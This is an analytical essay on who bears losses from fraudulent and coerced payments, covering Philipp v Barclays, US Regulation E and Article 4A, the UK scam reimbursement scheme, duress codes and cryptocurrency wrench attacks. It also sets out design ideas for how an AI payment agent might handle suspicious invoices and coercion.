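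The main attraction of this rule is certainty, since a bank that lacks actual knowledge can pay without worrying that a court will later decide it should have been suspicious. Lord Leggatt accepted that a customer could authorise a bank directly, and could even do so on these terms, but he would not assume she had unless the contract made it clear. The law protects people who rely on an agent's apparent authority because their reliance is reasonable. He saw no reason to protect a bank that had unreasonably ignored a warning sign, especially as it owes its customer a duty of reasonable care.

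Watts also wanted the test to vary with the type of agent and the circumstances. Lord Leggatt replied that a standard of reasonableness already varies. A court can consider the amount, the urgency, what the bank knows about the person giving the order, anything unusual about it, and how easily the bank could check.

Wadham College's *Wadham BCL Candidate Joseph Khaw's critical response to Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) summarises an article in which Joseph Khaw and John Yap criticise the reasoning on similar grounds. They argue that the bank's authority depends on the terms of the customer's mandate, and that Lord Leggatt had little basis for reading into it a requirement that agents be honest. They also point out that his approach changes the remedy. Courts used to make the bank compensate the customer for the loss it had caused, and could reduce the sum if she had been careless too. Now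 the bank must restore the account in full, and the customer need not prove that an inquiry would have uncovered the fraud. So a customer whose representative steals from her may recover everything from her bank, while Mrs Philipp could recover nothing for the same failure to ask questions.

Actual knowledge would be an awkward test for an AI agent, because it is hard to say what software knows and harder still to say whether it is deliberately ignoring something. Bergson quotes a better test from Lord Sumption in a 2015 case, which covers what a person would know if he reasonably understood "the information in his hands". Under that test, an AI agent with a supplier's old account number in its records would not be excused because it had never compared that number with the new one.

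### What the principal would want if she knew

An order can be clear and genuine even when the person who gave it would plainly not want it followed. In *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales*, an Australian case from 1978, Mr Justice McGarvie imagined a carrier who has orders to leave goods on a factory's loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. He also imagined a guard who has orders to deliver the week's wages to a paymaster, but the paymaster has just told the guard he plans to steal them. McGarvie concluded that a bank should not carry out an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customers would not want it carried out "if they were aware of the circumstances known to the bank".

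This test seems well suited to AI agents, because an agent applying it would respect the principal's wishes without treating her words as conclusive evidence of them. However, the Supreme Court did not adopt it. Lord Leggatt said the court had not heard full argument on the test and could decide the case without it.

He did explain that the test would not have helped Mrs Philipp, because it applies only when the agent knows something the principal does not. The payments were huge by the standards of her account and were going abroad to companies she had never dealt with, but she knew all of that herself. If the police gave a bank reliable information that a customer's order was the result of fraud, and she did not know it, the bank might be right to hold the payment, tell her and ask whether she still wanted to go ahead. Barclays received its warning only after both payments had gone.

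It is debatable whether she knew everything that mattered. She knew each fact about her payments, but bank staff would have had a much better idea of how often that combination of facts means fraud. An AI agent may also recognise a common scam from details that its owner has seen but not understood. It would be odd for the agent to withhold that knowledge just because its owner already has the details.

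The problem is harder if the principal hears the warning and rejects it. Mrs Philipp had heard a detective's warning before she ordered either payment. If being "aware" of the fraud means only that someone has told her about it, Barclays could have repeated the warning and then paid. If it means believing the truth, she would not have wanted the payments made, and the bank should have refused. The second reading would have saved her money, but it would also let an agent override any principal it considered mistaken. The Supreme Court did not choose between them. Lord Leggatt's suggested response to a police warning ends with a question to the customer, and the bank's right to refuse her order on 19 March came from its contract.

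### The late attempt to get the money back

Mrs Philipp also argued that Barclays should have tried to recall the £700,000 by 16 March, when the police contacted it. Lord Leggatt rejected this for the period before she reported the fraud on 27 March, because until then she had not withdrawn her orders and had tried to send more money. The bank's terms let it refuse a new payment, but it had no authority to reverse the earlier ones against her wishes.

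Once she reported the fraud, however, staff arguably should have asked whether she wanted Barclays to attempt a recall, and she would surely have said yes. The bank did not try until 31 May, and its attempts failed. Lord Leggatt thought the chance of recovering anything even in late March was slim, but he allowed this part of the claim to continue. Claimants have since tried other ways around the judgment, including in two 2025 High Court cases discussed in Linklaters' *High Court continues to grapple with the scope of the Quincecare duty*.

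### The Court of Appeal's case for a wider duty

All three Court of Appeal judges had sided with Mrs Philipp. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2022), Lord Justice Birss began with a bank that knows an order will hand its customer's money to a thief. The bank would surely breach its duty of care by carrying out that order. The only remaining question is how much less than certainty should make it pause, and the threshold had already been set in *Quincecare* at reasonable grounds. The argument applies whether the order comes from a crooked chairman or a deceived customer, because the duty exists to protect the customer, who needs protection in both cases.

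To resist this, Barclays had to argue that even if it had known about the fraud, its only relevant duty to Mrs Philipp was to pay. It added that money-laundering rules would have stopped the payment in practice. Birss found this unconvincing because a duty owed to the regulator did not show that the bank owed nothing to its customer.

He also thought the practical objections were exaggerated. Banks held to the standard of an ordinary prudent banker would not have to question the millions of small transfers they process. They might well have to pause when a customer with a modest income visited an unfamiliar branch to send £400,000 to an oil company in the Emirates, days after the money had arrived in her account. A 2017 industry code already covered training staff to recognise such risks. Whether ordinary banks were doing this in 2018 was a question of fact, so he wanted a trial.

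Lord Leggatt accepted that this approach was logical if Steyn's reasoning in *Quincecare* was right. He rejected that reasoning because it let courts balance the convenience of banks against the prevention of fraud instead of working out what the bank and its customer had agreed. His version is a tidier account of English contract law, but it does not fully answer Birss's example of a bank that knows about the fraud. His remarks about police information partly address it by suggesting that a bank may sometimes have to tell a deceived customer what it has learned before it pays.

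The events of March 2018 support both sides. Questions alone might well have achieved nothing, because the couple were lying to the bank and had already dismissed the police. Judge Russen left that issue for trial, which the main claim never reached. But Mrs Philipp's lawyers wanted the bank to delay the payments as well as ask about them, and a delay of a little over two weeks would have been enough. A genuine buyer with a deadline would have suffered the same delay, though.

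The question is also still open in the United States. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer who lost $390,000 in a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC said it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has allowed his lawsuit to go forward.

### How far an AI agent resembles a bank

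English judges have given practical reasons for not expecting banks to question many orders. In the case of the gambling solicitor, Lord Justice May mentioned the vast number of cheques banks handle every day and said he would expect them to stop one only rarely. Lord Leggatt added that customers expect speed and a payment order leaves the bank very little latitude.

The first of these reasons applies weakly to a small firm's AI agent, which may pay a few dozen invoices a month. A large company's agents might process far more, but even then software can compare every account number with the one on file with very little computation. If the agent asks the owner about every invoice, though, she will probably start approving them without reading them. So volume is a good reason to interrupt her less often, but not to skip the checks.

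An agent can pay an invoice within seconds, but it can usually wait for an answer without paying late, because suppliers commonly allow days or weeks. A bank has less freedom to wait, because its customers and the operators of the payment systems it uses expect prompt transfers.

The biggest difference is discretion. Mrs Philipp told Barclays exactly how much to pay and to whom. An owner who tells an AI agent to "pay the routine invoices" leaves it to decide which invoices are routine and whether each one is genuine. On Lord Leggatt's reasoning, an agent must use care in making those decisions. If the owner instead tells the same agent to pay £840 to a particular account, its position is much closer to the bank's.

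An AI agent may also have more information than a bank. Barclays could see the payments but not the calls that led to them, while an agent that reads the firm's mail may see the fraudster's message. The agent is therefore more likely than a bank to have information its owner lacks, which is the situation the *Ryan* test covers.

Finally, *Philipp* was about who should bear a loss. Barclays did not have to refuse the £700,000 payment, but that does not mean making it served the customer well, and an owner can ask more of her agent than the law requires of a bank. In the £840 case, an agent that asked only "Do you want to make this payment?" would be doing no more than Barclays did in its telephone calls. It should tell her that the account number has changed and that the request came from an address the supplier has never used. If she replies that she has already rung the supplier on its usual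 number and confirmed the change, the agent has nothing to add and should pay.

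## Refund rules for forced and fraudulent payments

The UK Supreme Court rejected most of Mrs Philipp's claim and left the question of refunds to Parliament. Britain and the United States both have refund rules that settle many such losses without a lawsuit. The American rules mostly depend on whether a thief or the customer sent the money. Britain used to make much the same distinction, but since October 2024 its banks have also had to repay many customers whom fraudsters tricked into sending the money themselves.

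### Force, deception and the cash machine

The main American rule for personal accounts is Regulation E, which covers debit cards, cash machines and payment apps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes it with official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiates it "without actual authority" and the customer gets no benefit. The bank must then refund the transfer, minus a limited sum that the customer may have to bear.

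One comment covers misuse of an account by someone the customer trusts. Suppose a man gives his flatmate his debit card and PIN so that she can withdraw $100, and she withdraws $400. He is liable for the whole $400, even though he authorized only $100, because the bank had no way of knowing about the limit. He also remains liable for anything else she takes until he tells the bank that she may no longer use the account. Anyone who gives an AI agent a login may face the same risk.

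Another comment protects him if the flatmate robbed him of the card or tricked him out of it. Her withdrawals are then unauthorized, since a person who gives up a card because of a threat or a lie has not chosen to give anyone access.

The third comment covers a case in which a robber forces a customer to withdraw money from a cash machine with her own card and PIN and hand it over. Under a literal reading of the definition, this transfer is authorized because she initiated it herself, but the comment treats it as unauthorized because she was forced to make it.

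None of the comments does the same for a customer who makes a transfer because of a lie. If a fraudster posing as a landlord persuades her to send a $2,000 deposit from her banking app, Regulation E generally gives her no refund because she initiated the transfer herself. In contract law, force and fraud can each entitle a victim to undo a deal with the wrongdoer, but a victim seeking a refund from her own bank is in a much better position if the wrongdoer used force.

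The comment on force mentions only cash machines, which leaves a gap now that people bank on their phones. If a robber takes a woman's phone and passcode and sends himself $2,000, the transfer is unauthorized because he obtained access by robbery. If he forces her to send it, she loses the same amount, but because she initiated the transfer, she would have to persuade the bank or a court that the comment also covers phones.

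Deceived customers have tried other ways to recover their money, with mixed results. Pape (2026) reports in *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* that a New York judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss the state's suit, which accuses the operator of the Zelle payment network of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. But a federal judge dismissed a claim that Citibank had ignored warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from a man's family trusts, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*.

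### Tricked into giving away a password

Many frauds fall between the stolen card and the false landlord. For example, a caller claims to be from the bank's security team and asks a customer to read out the code just sent to her phone. He uses it to log in and empty her account. Because she gave him the code willingly, the bank might argue that she gave him access, like the man who gave his flatmate the card.

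The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* reject that argument. The transfer is unauthorized because the caller made it with a code obtained by fraud. A customer tricked into sharing her login has not "furnished" it in the sense that makes a cardholder liable when she trusts someone with her card. If the caller had instead talked her into typing the payment herself, she would generally have had no right to a refund.

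Carelessness does not change this. A customer who writes her PIN on her debit card owes no more than one who memorised it, and the bank's contract cannot make her liable for more. The CFPB last updated its answers on trickery and negligence in June 2021, and they were still on its website in June 2026. They are guidance, but each is based on an official comment to the regulation. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve's compliance journal, restates the rule on negligence.

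A customer can lose more by reporting a theft late. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is missing, she bears at most $50. After that the maximum is $500, but there is no cap on her losses from transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft. The bank can charge her for the later transfers only if it shows that a prompt report would have stopped them.

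In two of Benton's examples, a customer learns on Monday that somebody has stolen her card but does not tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she can owe $500, because a report by Wednesday would have prevented the larger theft. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150. The thief takes $700 in both cases, but she pays mainly for the theft that her delay allowed.

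Someone acting for the customer may also notify the bank, and the law treats the bank as notified once it knows of circumstances that give it reason to believe an unauthorized transfer has happened or may happen. The bank must start investigating promptly and cannot wait for the customer to send more information. This rule is useful for anyone who handles other people's money, because a victim in hospital or in danger may be slow to call.

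### New York's case against Citibank

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, exempts wire transfers, which people use for some of their largest payments. In 2024, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank over thefts by wire from customers' accounts. Citibank asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge J. Paul Oetken let part of it go ahead in his *Opinion and Order* of January 2025.

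New York and Citibank disagree about whether an online wire is one transfer or two. New York says there are two. First, someone orders a payment on the bank's website, which takes money out of the customer's account. Then the bank wires the money to another bank. On this view, only the second step is exempt. Citibank says the whole thing is one wire. Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) reports that courts elsewhere disagree, with some in California siding with the banks.

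Banks told the court that the ruling could force them to make costly changes or restrict online wires, according to *Banks Say Court's 'Novel' Ruling Upends Wire Transfer Business* (Bachman, 2025). The CFPB had filed a brief supporting New York under President Biden, but Law360 reported in March 2025 that the agency was withdrawing it as "inappropriate".

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that September to hear Citibank's appeal (Orrick, *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers*, 2025). The judges seemed receptive to the bank's argument at the hearing on 6 April 2026, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). They had not ruled by early May, when Cozen O'Connor expected a decision later in the year.

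A win for New York would help customers whose accounts thieves had broken into. It would do little for someone like Mrs Philipp, who ordered the wire herself, because a transfer would still have to be unauthorized to qualify for a refund.

### How a business can be bound by an order it never gave

Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers wires and many other electronic transfers by American businesses. Courts applying it focus on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith, as Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* (2025) explains.

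Under section 4A-202, a payment order binds a business that authorized it or is responsible for it under the law of agency. An unauthorized order can also bind the business if the business and its bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith.

Suppose a thief infects a bookkeeper's computer, captures the firm's password and security code, and orders a $40,000 wire. The bank checks both and sends the money. Nobody at the firm knew about the payment, but the firm can lose the full $40,000. If the thief had used the same method to take money from the bookkeeper's personal account through a payment app, the bookkeeper would have been entitled to most or all of it back.

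Whether a procedure is reasonable depends partly on the customer. A court considers what the bank knew about the usual size and frequency of the firm's payments, what other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If a firm rejects a reasonable procedure because it prefers a simpler one, and agrees in writing to be bound by orders that pass the simpler one, it will find it hard to dispute those orders later. A firm can protect itself by giving the bank written limits, such as a ban on foreign transfers. If the bank disregards such a limit, it generally cannot hold the firm to the order.

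Section 4A-203 also lets the firm avoid the loss if it proves that the thief was not someone it had trusted with payments or security, and that he did not get access or information from a source the firm controlled. A firm whose codes leaked from the bank's own systems could meet this test. The firm with the infected computer could not, even if it had taken every sensible precaution, because the law puts the loss on whoever controlled the source of the leak, largely regardless of fault.

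If a fraudster deceives a business owner into ordering a wire, the owner's order is authorized, so the fraudster does not need to get past the checks her firm and its bank agreed on. An owner who orders a wire at gunpoint probably has no stronger claim against the bank. Even if a court decided that she had not authorized the order, the order could still bind her firm if it passed those checks.

This is harsh, but banks need to know when a payment is final. Cozen O'Connor contrasts Article 4A, which favours speed and certainty, with Regulation E, which allows time to investigate and reverse a payment. A business that wants time to check a payment has to build that time in before the order reaches the bank.

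### Britain's two routes to a refund

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if a thief used a lost or stolen card or login, or all of it if she was grossly negligent with her security details. If she denies making a payment, the bank's record that someone used her login does not necessarily prove that she made it. The Treasury began consulting on changes to these regulations in July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Modernising payment services regulation* (2026).

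The second route is for authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into ordering the payment. Many British banks used to repay such victims under a voluntary code. In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator made repayment compulsory for transfers over Faster Payments, the network behind most everyday bank transfers, and the Bank of England did the same for CHAPS, which handles larger ones. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, sets out the main terms:

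- The bank must repay up to £85,000 per claim, although it can choose to repay more.
- It may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- It must normally pay within five business days. It can pause the clock to gather information, for up to 35 business days in all.
- The customer must report the fraud within 13 months.
- The sending bank repays the victim, and the receiving bank covers half the cost.

The scheme covers individuals, charities and very small businesses. If the owner of a qualifying firm pays £840 to a fraudster posing as her supplier, she should get at least £740 back. Larger companies have no claim under the scheme.

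The bank can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. It cannot refuse for negligence, or deduct the excess, if a vulnerability seriously affected the customer's ability to protect herself. The scheme also excludes ordinary disputes with a seller, card payments, foreign transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. It would not have helped Mrs Philipp, whose money went abroad.

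Britain's scheme was written for payments obtained by deception, so it fits payments obtained by threats poorly. Frontier defines the fraud as one in which the victim is "manipulated, deceived or persuaded" into paying. A woman who sends £2,000 to a man holding a knife knows what is happening. Her better argument may be that she never consented to the payment, so the bank should treat it as unauthorised.

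### Time to check

Since 30 October 2024, the UK's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have also allowed a bank to delay a suspicious domestic payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. Previously, the bank had to complete most such payments by the end of the next business day.

To delay a payment, the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the order results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It must also need the time to contact her or somebody else, such as the police, before it decides whether to pay. It has to tell her about the delay and the reasons for it, unless the law forbids that, and it must cover any interest or charges the delay causes her.

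A bank that suspects fraud can therefore wait without breaking its promise to pay, and an honest customer loses a few days at most. But waiting alone does not change the mind of a customer as thoroughly deceived as Mrs Philipp. The extra days are most useful if the bank spends them finding out something the customer does not know.

### Whether paying refunds makes banks prevent fraud

In the scheme's first 18 months, to the end of March 2026, banks repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days. But only about 301,500 of about 438,000 claims qualified.

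Frontier also counted losses that the scheme does not cover. By that measure, banks repaid 54% of losses before the scheme and 65% afterwards. The rate ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly because firms recorded claims differently and partly because they disagreed about who deserved a refund. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of care, while some rejected none for that reason.

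The argument for making banks pay is that they see far more fraud than their customers do and can prevent it more easily. The receiving bank can also spot accounts that thieves use to collect money. Before the scheme, the receiving bank generally had no duty to repay victims, so it gained little from closing these accounts quickly.

Frontier found some support for this. Fraud losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower per month in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, and so had the most to lose, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. In interviews, firms said the scheme had led them to add or speed up measures such as payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money.

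The scheme may not have caused the whole fall. It applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group, and firms with unusually high fraud rates might have improved anyway. But the receiving banks' new liability gave them a clear reason to act, and what they reported suggests they responded to it.

Some fraud also seems to have moved to payments the scheme does not cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the scheme began.

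Frontier estimates that the scheme costs payment firms between £44 million and £56 million a year, on top of the refunds. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the scheme caused the rise in international fraud, and if frauds that victims have yet to report have also fallen, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the scheme is probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

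Banks object that they are paying for other companies' failures. In response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) pointed out that most scams start online or through telecoms networks, while only banks reimburse the victims. The Payment Systems Regulator partly agrees. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, its managing director, David Geale, called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms firms. This is a good reason to make those firms share the cost, but a weaker reason to let banks stop paying, since banks can still catch frauds that begin elsewhere.

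### Careless customers and false claims

The other main objection is that customers who expect a refund will stop being careful. This concern helped to reduce the cap to £85,000. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* says it was originally going to be £415,000. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Draft cost benefit analysis* (2024) predicted that a lower limit would reduce carelessness and the financial risk to payment firms. Frontier found that the lower cap still covered more than 99% of qualifying claims in full.

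So far there is little sign of recklessness by customers. Banks rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. These figures probably understate the problem, since banks told Frontier they find the negligence exception hard to use even when they think a customer was careless.

The regulator's survey of more than 1,500 adults found that reimbursed victims felt more vigilant afterwards, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*. The finding is plausible because a refund does not undo the fright or embarrassment, though people may not describe their own habits accurately.

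Perhaps the best explanation for the lack of recklessness is that only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025. A promise of a refund cannot make people careless if they do not know about it. The early evidence is therefore a poor guide to how people will behave once the scheme is familiar.

A customer could also invent a fraud, perhaps by sending money to a friend and claiming that a stranger had deceived her. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. A few banks suspect that false claims have increased but say they cannot prove it. This is unsurprising, since a real fraud and a staged one look the same in a bank's records. The two banks split each refund equally, which at least gives both a reason to investigate.

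Data from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, suggest that people take 18 months on average to report an investment scam. The scheme allows only 13 months, so many of these victims will be too late. Because of this delay, Frontier's figures for the first year also missed many such scams. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) includes a review of the time limit. A formal consultation on changes to the scheme is planned for December 2026, and decisions are due in May 2027.

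## Duress codes: signalling coercion while appearing to comply

A duress code is a second code that seems to work just like the ordinary one but also sends a silent alarm. It is meant to help while the threat is still going on, whereas refund rules help only after the money has gone.

Many burglar alarms have a duress code. A shopkeeper might type 4175 each morning to switch off the alarm. If a robber is standing behind her, she types 4157 instead. The alarm still switches off, so he sees nothing unusual, but the alarm company learns that someone is forcing her to let them in.

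Pilots can report a hijacking by setting their transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, to 7500. The code is public, so it works only if the hijacker doesn't notice the setting. American controllers ask the pilot to verify the code in case it was a mistake. If the pilot confirms it or doesn't answer, the controllers ask nothing more and alert the authorities.

A victim can use a duress code to alert a bank or an AI agent to coercion that no identity check can detect. This matters because the victim may be the only person who knows about the threat and is willing to report it. Duress codes don't help when the victim is deceived. Mrs Philipp would not have used one, since she thought she was protecting her savings. They also don't stop an impostor who has stolen the ordinary code and can enter that instead.

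### What an attacker can demand

*Panic Passwords*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientists Clark and Hengartner, examines whether duress codes still work against an attacker who knows about them. It assumes that the attacker understands the system, since its design is public, and can watch the victim type. He can also make her log in several times with different passwords, or make her write down every password she knows and then pick one himself.

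Whether one real code and one duress code are enough depends on what the burglar wants. If he could not escape before the police arrived, he needs the alarm never to go off. If he makes the shopkeeper type both codes, the alarm will go off. His best option is to make her write both down and choose one at random, which gives him an even chance of avoiding the alarm. With nine duress codes and one real one, his chance would fall to one in ten.

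A robber at a cash machine may have an easier task. Clark and Hengartner imagine a machine that responds to the duress code by calling the police and paying out marked notes. The robber expects to be gone before the police come, so he only needs one batch of unmarked notes. He makes his victim withdraw money twice with different PINs, one of which must be real.

One solution is to lock the account whenever someone enters two different valid PINs, in either order, within a set period, and to keep it locked for longer than a robber can stay. If only the duress PIN locked the account, the robber could threaten to hurt the victim if it locked. The scheme still fails if he knows that she has just used her real PIN, because any PIN that then locks the account must be a duress code.

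A lock is also little help against someone who can apply pressure for weeks, such as an employer who wants to control how an employee votes online. He could keep demanding new passwords until she ran out of false ones. Clark and Hengartner suggest a password made of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words would count as a duress password, and the server would appear to accept a vote cast with one but discard it. The voter could invent as many of these as she needed. Most typing errors would produce a non-word, which the server would reject.

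An attacker who can see the result is the hardest to deceive. If a server responds to a duress password with false customer records, he can demand another password and compare the two sets. If they differ, at least one is false. Clark and Hengartner had no general solution. They also warned that an attacker could ignore the codes and force the victim to reset her password, so for important accounts they recommended setting passwords somewhere safe, such as a bank branch.

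They did not test any of these schemes on people and called for studies of how well users would cope. Someone may be too frightened to remember a scheme, which would make it useless to them even if it is sound in theory.

### The emergency PIN for cash machines

The fact-checking site Snopes says that typing your PIN backwards at a cash machine does not call the police, contrary to a popular chain message. An American inventor, Joseph Zingher, patented such a system in 1998, but no bank ever bought it, and banks in Kansas turned down even a free trial.

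In 2009, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study emergency PINs and alarm buttons for cash machines, including how many crimes they would prevent and at what cost. FTC staff could not estimate either for the *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), because no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN and crime records rarely showed whether a robber had struck before or after the withdrawal. They relied on what banks, manufacturers, inventors and local officials told them.

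A customer cannot signal with an emergency PIN after she has taken out the cash. Some research suggested that most robbers already waited until after the withdrawal, and the others could easily learn to. Emergency PINs would then mainly help people whom kidnappers force to withdraw money, sometimes at one machine after another.

Help might also come too late. In 2006, police reached 26% of reported robberies within five minutes, and took six to ten minutes to reach another 39%. Banks worried that a customer who fumbled her second PIN would seem to be stalling, which might provoke the robber. Nobody had tried the system, and the FTC found no evidence for or against this concern.

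Zingher estimated that his system would cost about $25 per machine, or $10 million for the whole country, but he apparently left out licence fees and maintenance. Officials in Illinois had put the cost at $1,500 or more per machine, not including programming. Diebold, which makes cash machines, said the machines themselves probably would not need to change, but the software that checks PINs would.

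False alarms were the best-documented problem. In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo put emergency buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. They produced 500 alarms in less than six months, none of them genuine, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons. In Sharon Hill, Pennsylvania, customers mostly pressed the button because they thought it would call a bank employee.

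People are less likely to enter an emergency PIN by accident than to press a visible button, but false alarms could still outnumber real ones because real emergencies are very rare. Surveys cited by the FTC suggest one crime for every 1 million to 3.5 million cash machine transactions. If customers entered the emergency PIN by mistake once in 100,000 transactions, the police would get 10 to 35 false alarms for each real one, even if every victim managed to raise the alarm.

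The FTC concluded that the benefits of emergency PINs for ATMs might not justify the costs, but said its evidence was too weak to settle the question. According to HeraldNet's *Alas, a panic code for ATMs currently isn’t plausible*, the agency "couldn't recommend anything". Illinois had already weakened a bill requiring emergency PINs by letting banks choose whether to offer them, and similar bills in Kansas and Georgia had failed.

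Wells Fargo told the FTC that the safest thing a customer being robbed can do is hand over the money. This is sensible advice when the cash machine limits the loss to a few hundred dollars and the bank has to refund a forced withdrawal. It is much harder to follow if the robber wants everything the victim owns and nobody will pay her back.

### Limits, delays and second approvers

Other protections do not require a frightened person to signal anything. A withdrawal limit caps what a robber can take at once. A time lock delays a transfer, and a rule requiring a second approver prevents the owner from moving the money alone.

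Robbers test these protections when they attack cryptocurrency owners. These crimes are called wrench attacks, after a web comic in which a thief plans to get a password with a $5 wrench instead of breaking the encryption. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) bases that total for the first half of the year on figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis. Lopp (2025), in *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, points out that good cryptography does not help if the owner's body is the weak point.

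Some evidence suggests that payment limits deter robbers. In *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) studied 105 attacks reported in the press between 2014 and 2023, of which 70 succeeded and 29 failed. They think criminals choose cryptocurrency owners partly because it is hard to force someone to make a large bank payment, while a cryptocurrency transfer can be any size.

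Delays also saved victims' money in two of the 105 cases. The attackers forced the victim to start a transfer, but the cryptocurrency exchange held it for 24 hours and the victim stopped it. Two cases are weak evidence, and many attacks never reach the news. People interviewed for the study described 11 attacks, only two of which had been reported to the police.

The attackers may stay until the delay ends. In *Simple lock/unlock mechanism* (2018), the Bitcoin developer Kalle proposed letting owners freeze their coins so that releasing them would take several days. He admitted that robbers might hold an owner hostage for that long, which "may be worse", but thought this would be much harder than robbing someone and running away.

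Some kidnappers can still wait out a delay on transfers. CertiK (2026), a security company, describes a South Korean man whom kidnappers in Malaysia held for four days in April 2026, until his family paid about $3 million in cryptocurrency. A 24-hour delay would have expired while they still held him. It might have helped a couple near Paris whose attackers forced them to transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin during a home invasion in March 2026, although attackers can also wait inside a house.

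CertiK recorded 20 home invasions in the first half of 2026, compared with one in the same period of 2025. These figures cannot show whether delays work, because nobody knows how many of the victims used them. Attackers usually don't know beforehand whether a victim uses a delay, and a delay they don't know about can limit what they take but cannot deter them from attacking.

*A design bar for coercion resistant custody* (2026) argues that delaying a transfer can be worse than no protection, because an attacker has a reason to get rid of the owner while she can still cancel it. The system should therefore give him either no way to take the money or an immediate one, but "never a slower one". The paper proposes a second approver whom the attacker cannot reach, which means the owner no longer controls the money alone. The two victims who cancelled their transfers show that a slower path does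 not always end badly. But the argument is convincing for large sums, and the approver's location therefore seems to matter more than the length of the delay.

A spouse who lives with the owner is a poor choice of approver. CertiK says attackers often threaten relatives because they are easier to approach and the owner will give up almost anything to protect them. Garcia (2026), in *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault*, reports that five people were arrested for allegedly dousing an influencer's father in petrol. An accountant in another city who only approves payments during office hours would be much harder to threaten at the same time as the owner.

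Casa, which sells wallets that need several keys, advises victims that complying may be safest, and that they should tell the attacker if they cannot sign a transfer alone. It warns them not to rely on a decoy wallet. Ordekian and colleagues are more open to deception and suggest that wallets could produce false proof that they are empty. Casa's advice seems safer. Once robbers know that such proofs can be false, they have no reason to believe a real one, and an owner with nothing left cannot convince them to stop.

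### What an AI agent could do

Suppose a robber corners the owner of a small firm in her office and makes her tell her AI agent to send £20,000 to an account it has never paid before. The agent could refuse and say that it suspects duress. This keeps the money safe for the moment, but the robber can see the message too. He may think she tipped the agent off, and he will certainly tell her to override it. If she can, the refusal has put her in more danger without protecting the money.

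A standing rule avoids much of this. The owner could decide in advance that any payment over £1,000 to a new account must wait until the next working day and needs her accountant's approval. The agent would then give the same answer whether she was being robbed or buying a van, so it would not have to guess which, and its answer would not suggest to a robber that she had raised the alarm. She would also have authorized the delay herself, much as Barclays' terms allowed the bank to hold Mrs Philipp's last payment.

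If the owner can switch off the rule by telling the agent to ignore it, the robber will make her do that first, so the accountant should also have to approve any change to it. The accountant needs a better check than a phone call, since a threatened owner will say that everything is fine. He could ask to see her alone before he approves a payment this large. This will sometimes delay legitimate urgent payments.

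The owner could also arrange for an agreed phrase to trigger a covert alert. If she includes the phrase in an instruction, the agent makes the payment, up to a limit she has chosen, while the alert goes to someone she trusts. This works like the shopkeeper's alarm, except that a robber can ask an AI agent to list its rules, show its recent messages or explain what the phrase means. A separate program should therefore watch for the phrase and send the alert, and the agent should have no access to its records. The program should react only to the owner's messages, or a stranger could set it off by putting the phrase in an invoice.

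Pretending to pay is riskier than paying a limited amount. British bank transfers often arrive within seconds, so an accomplice watching the receiving account would soon notice that the money was missing.

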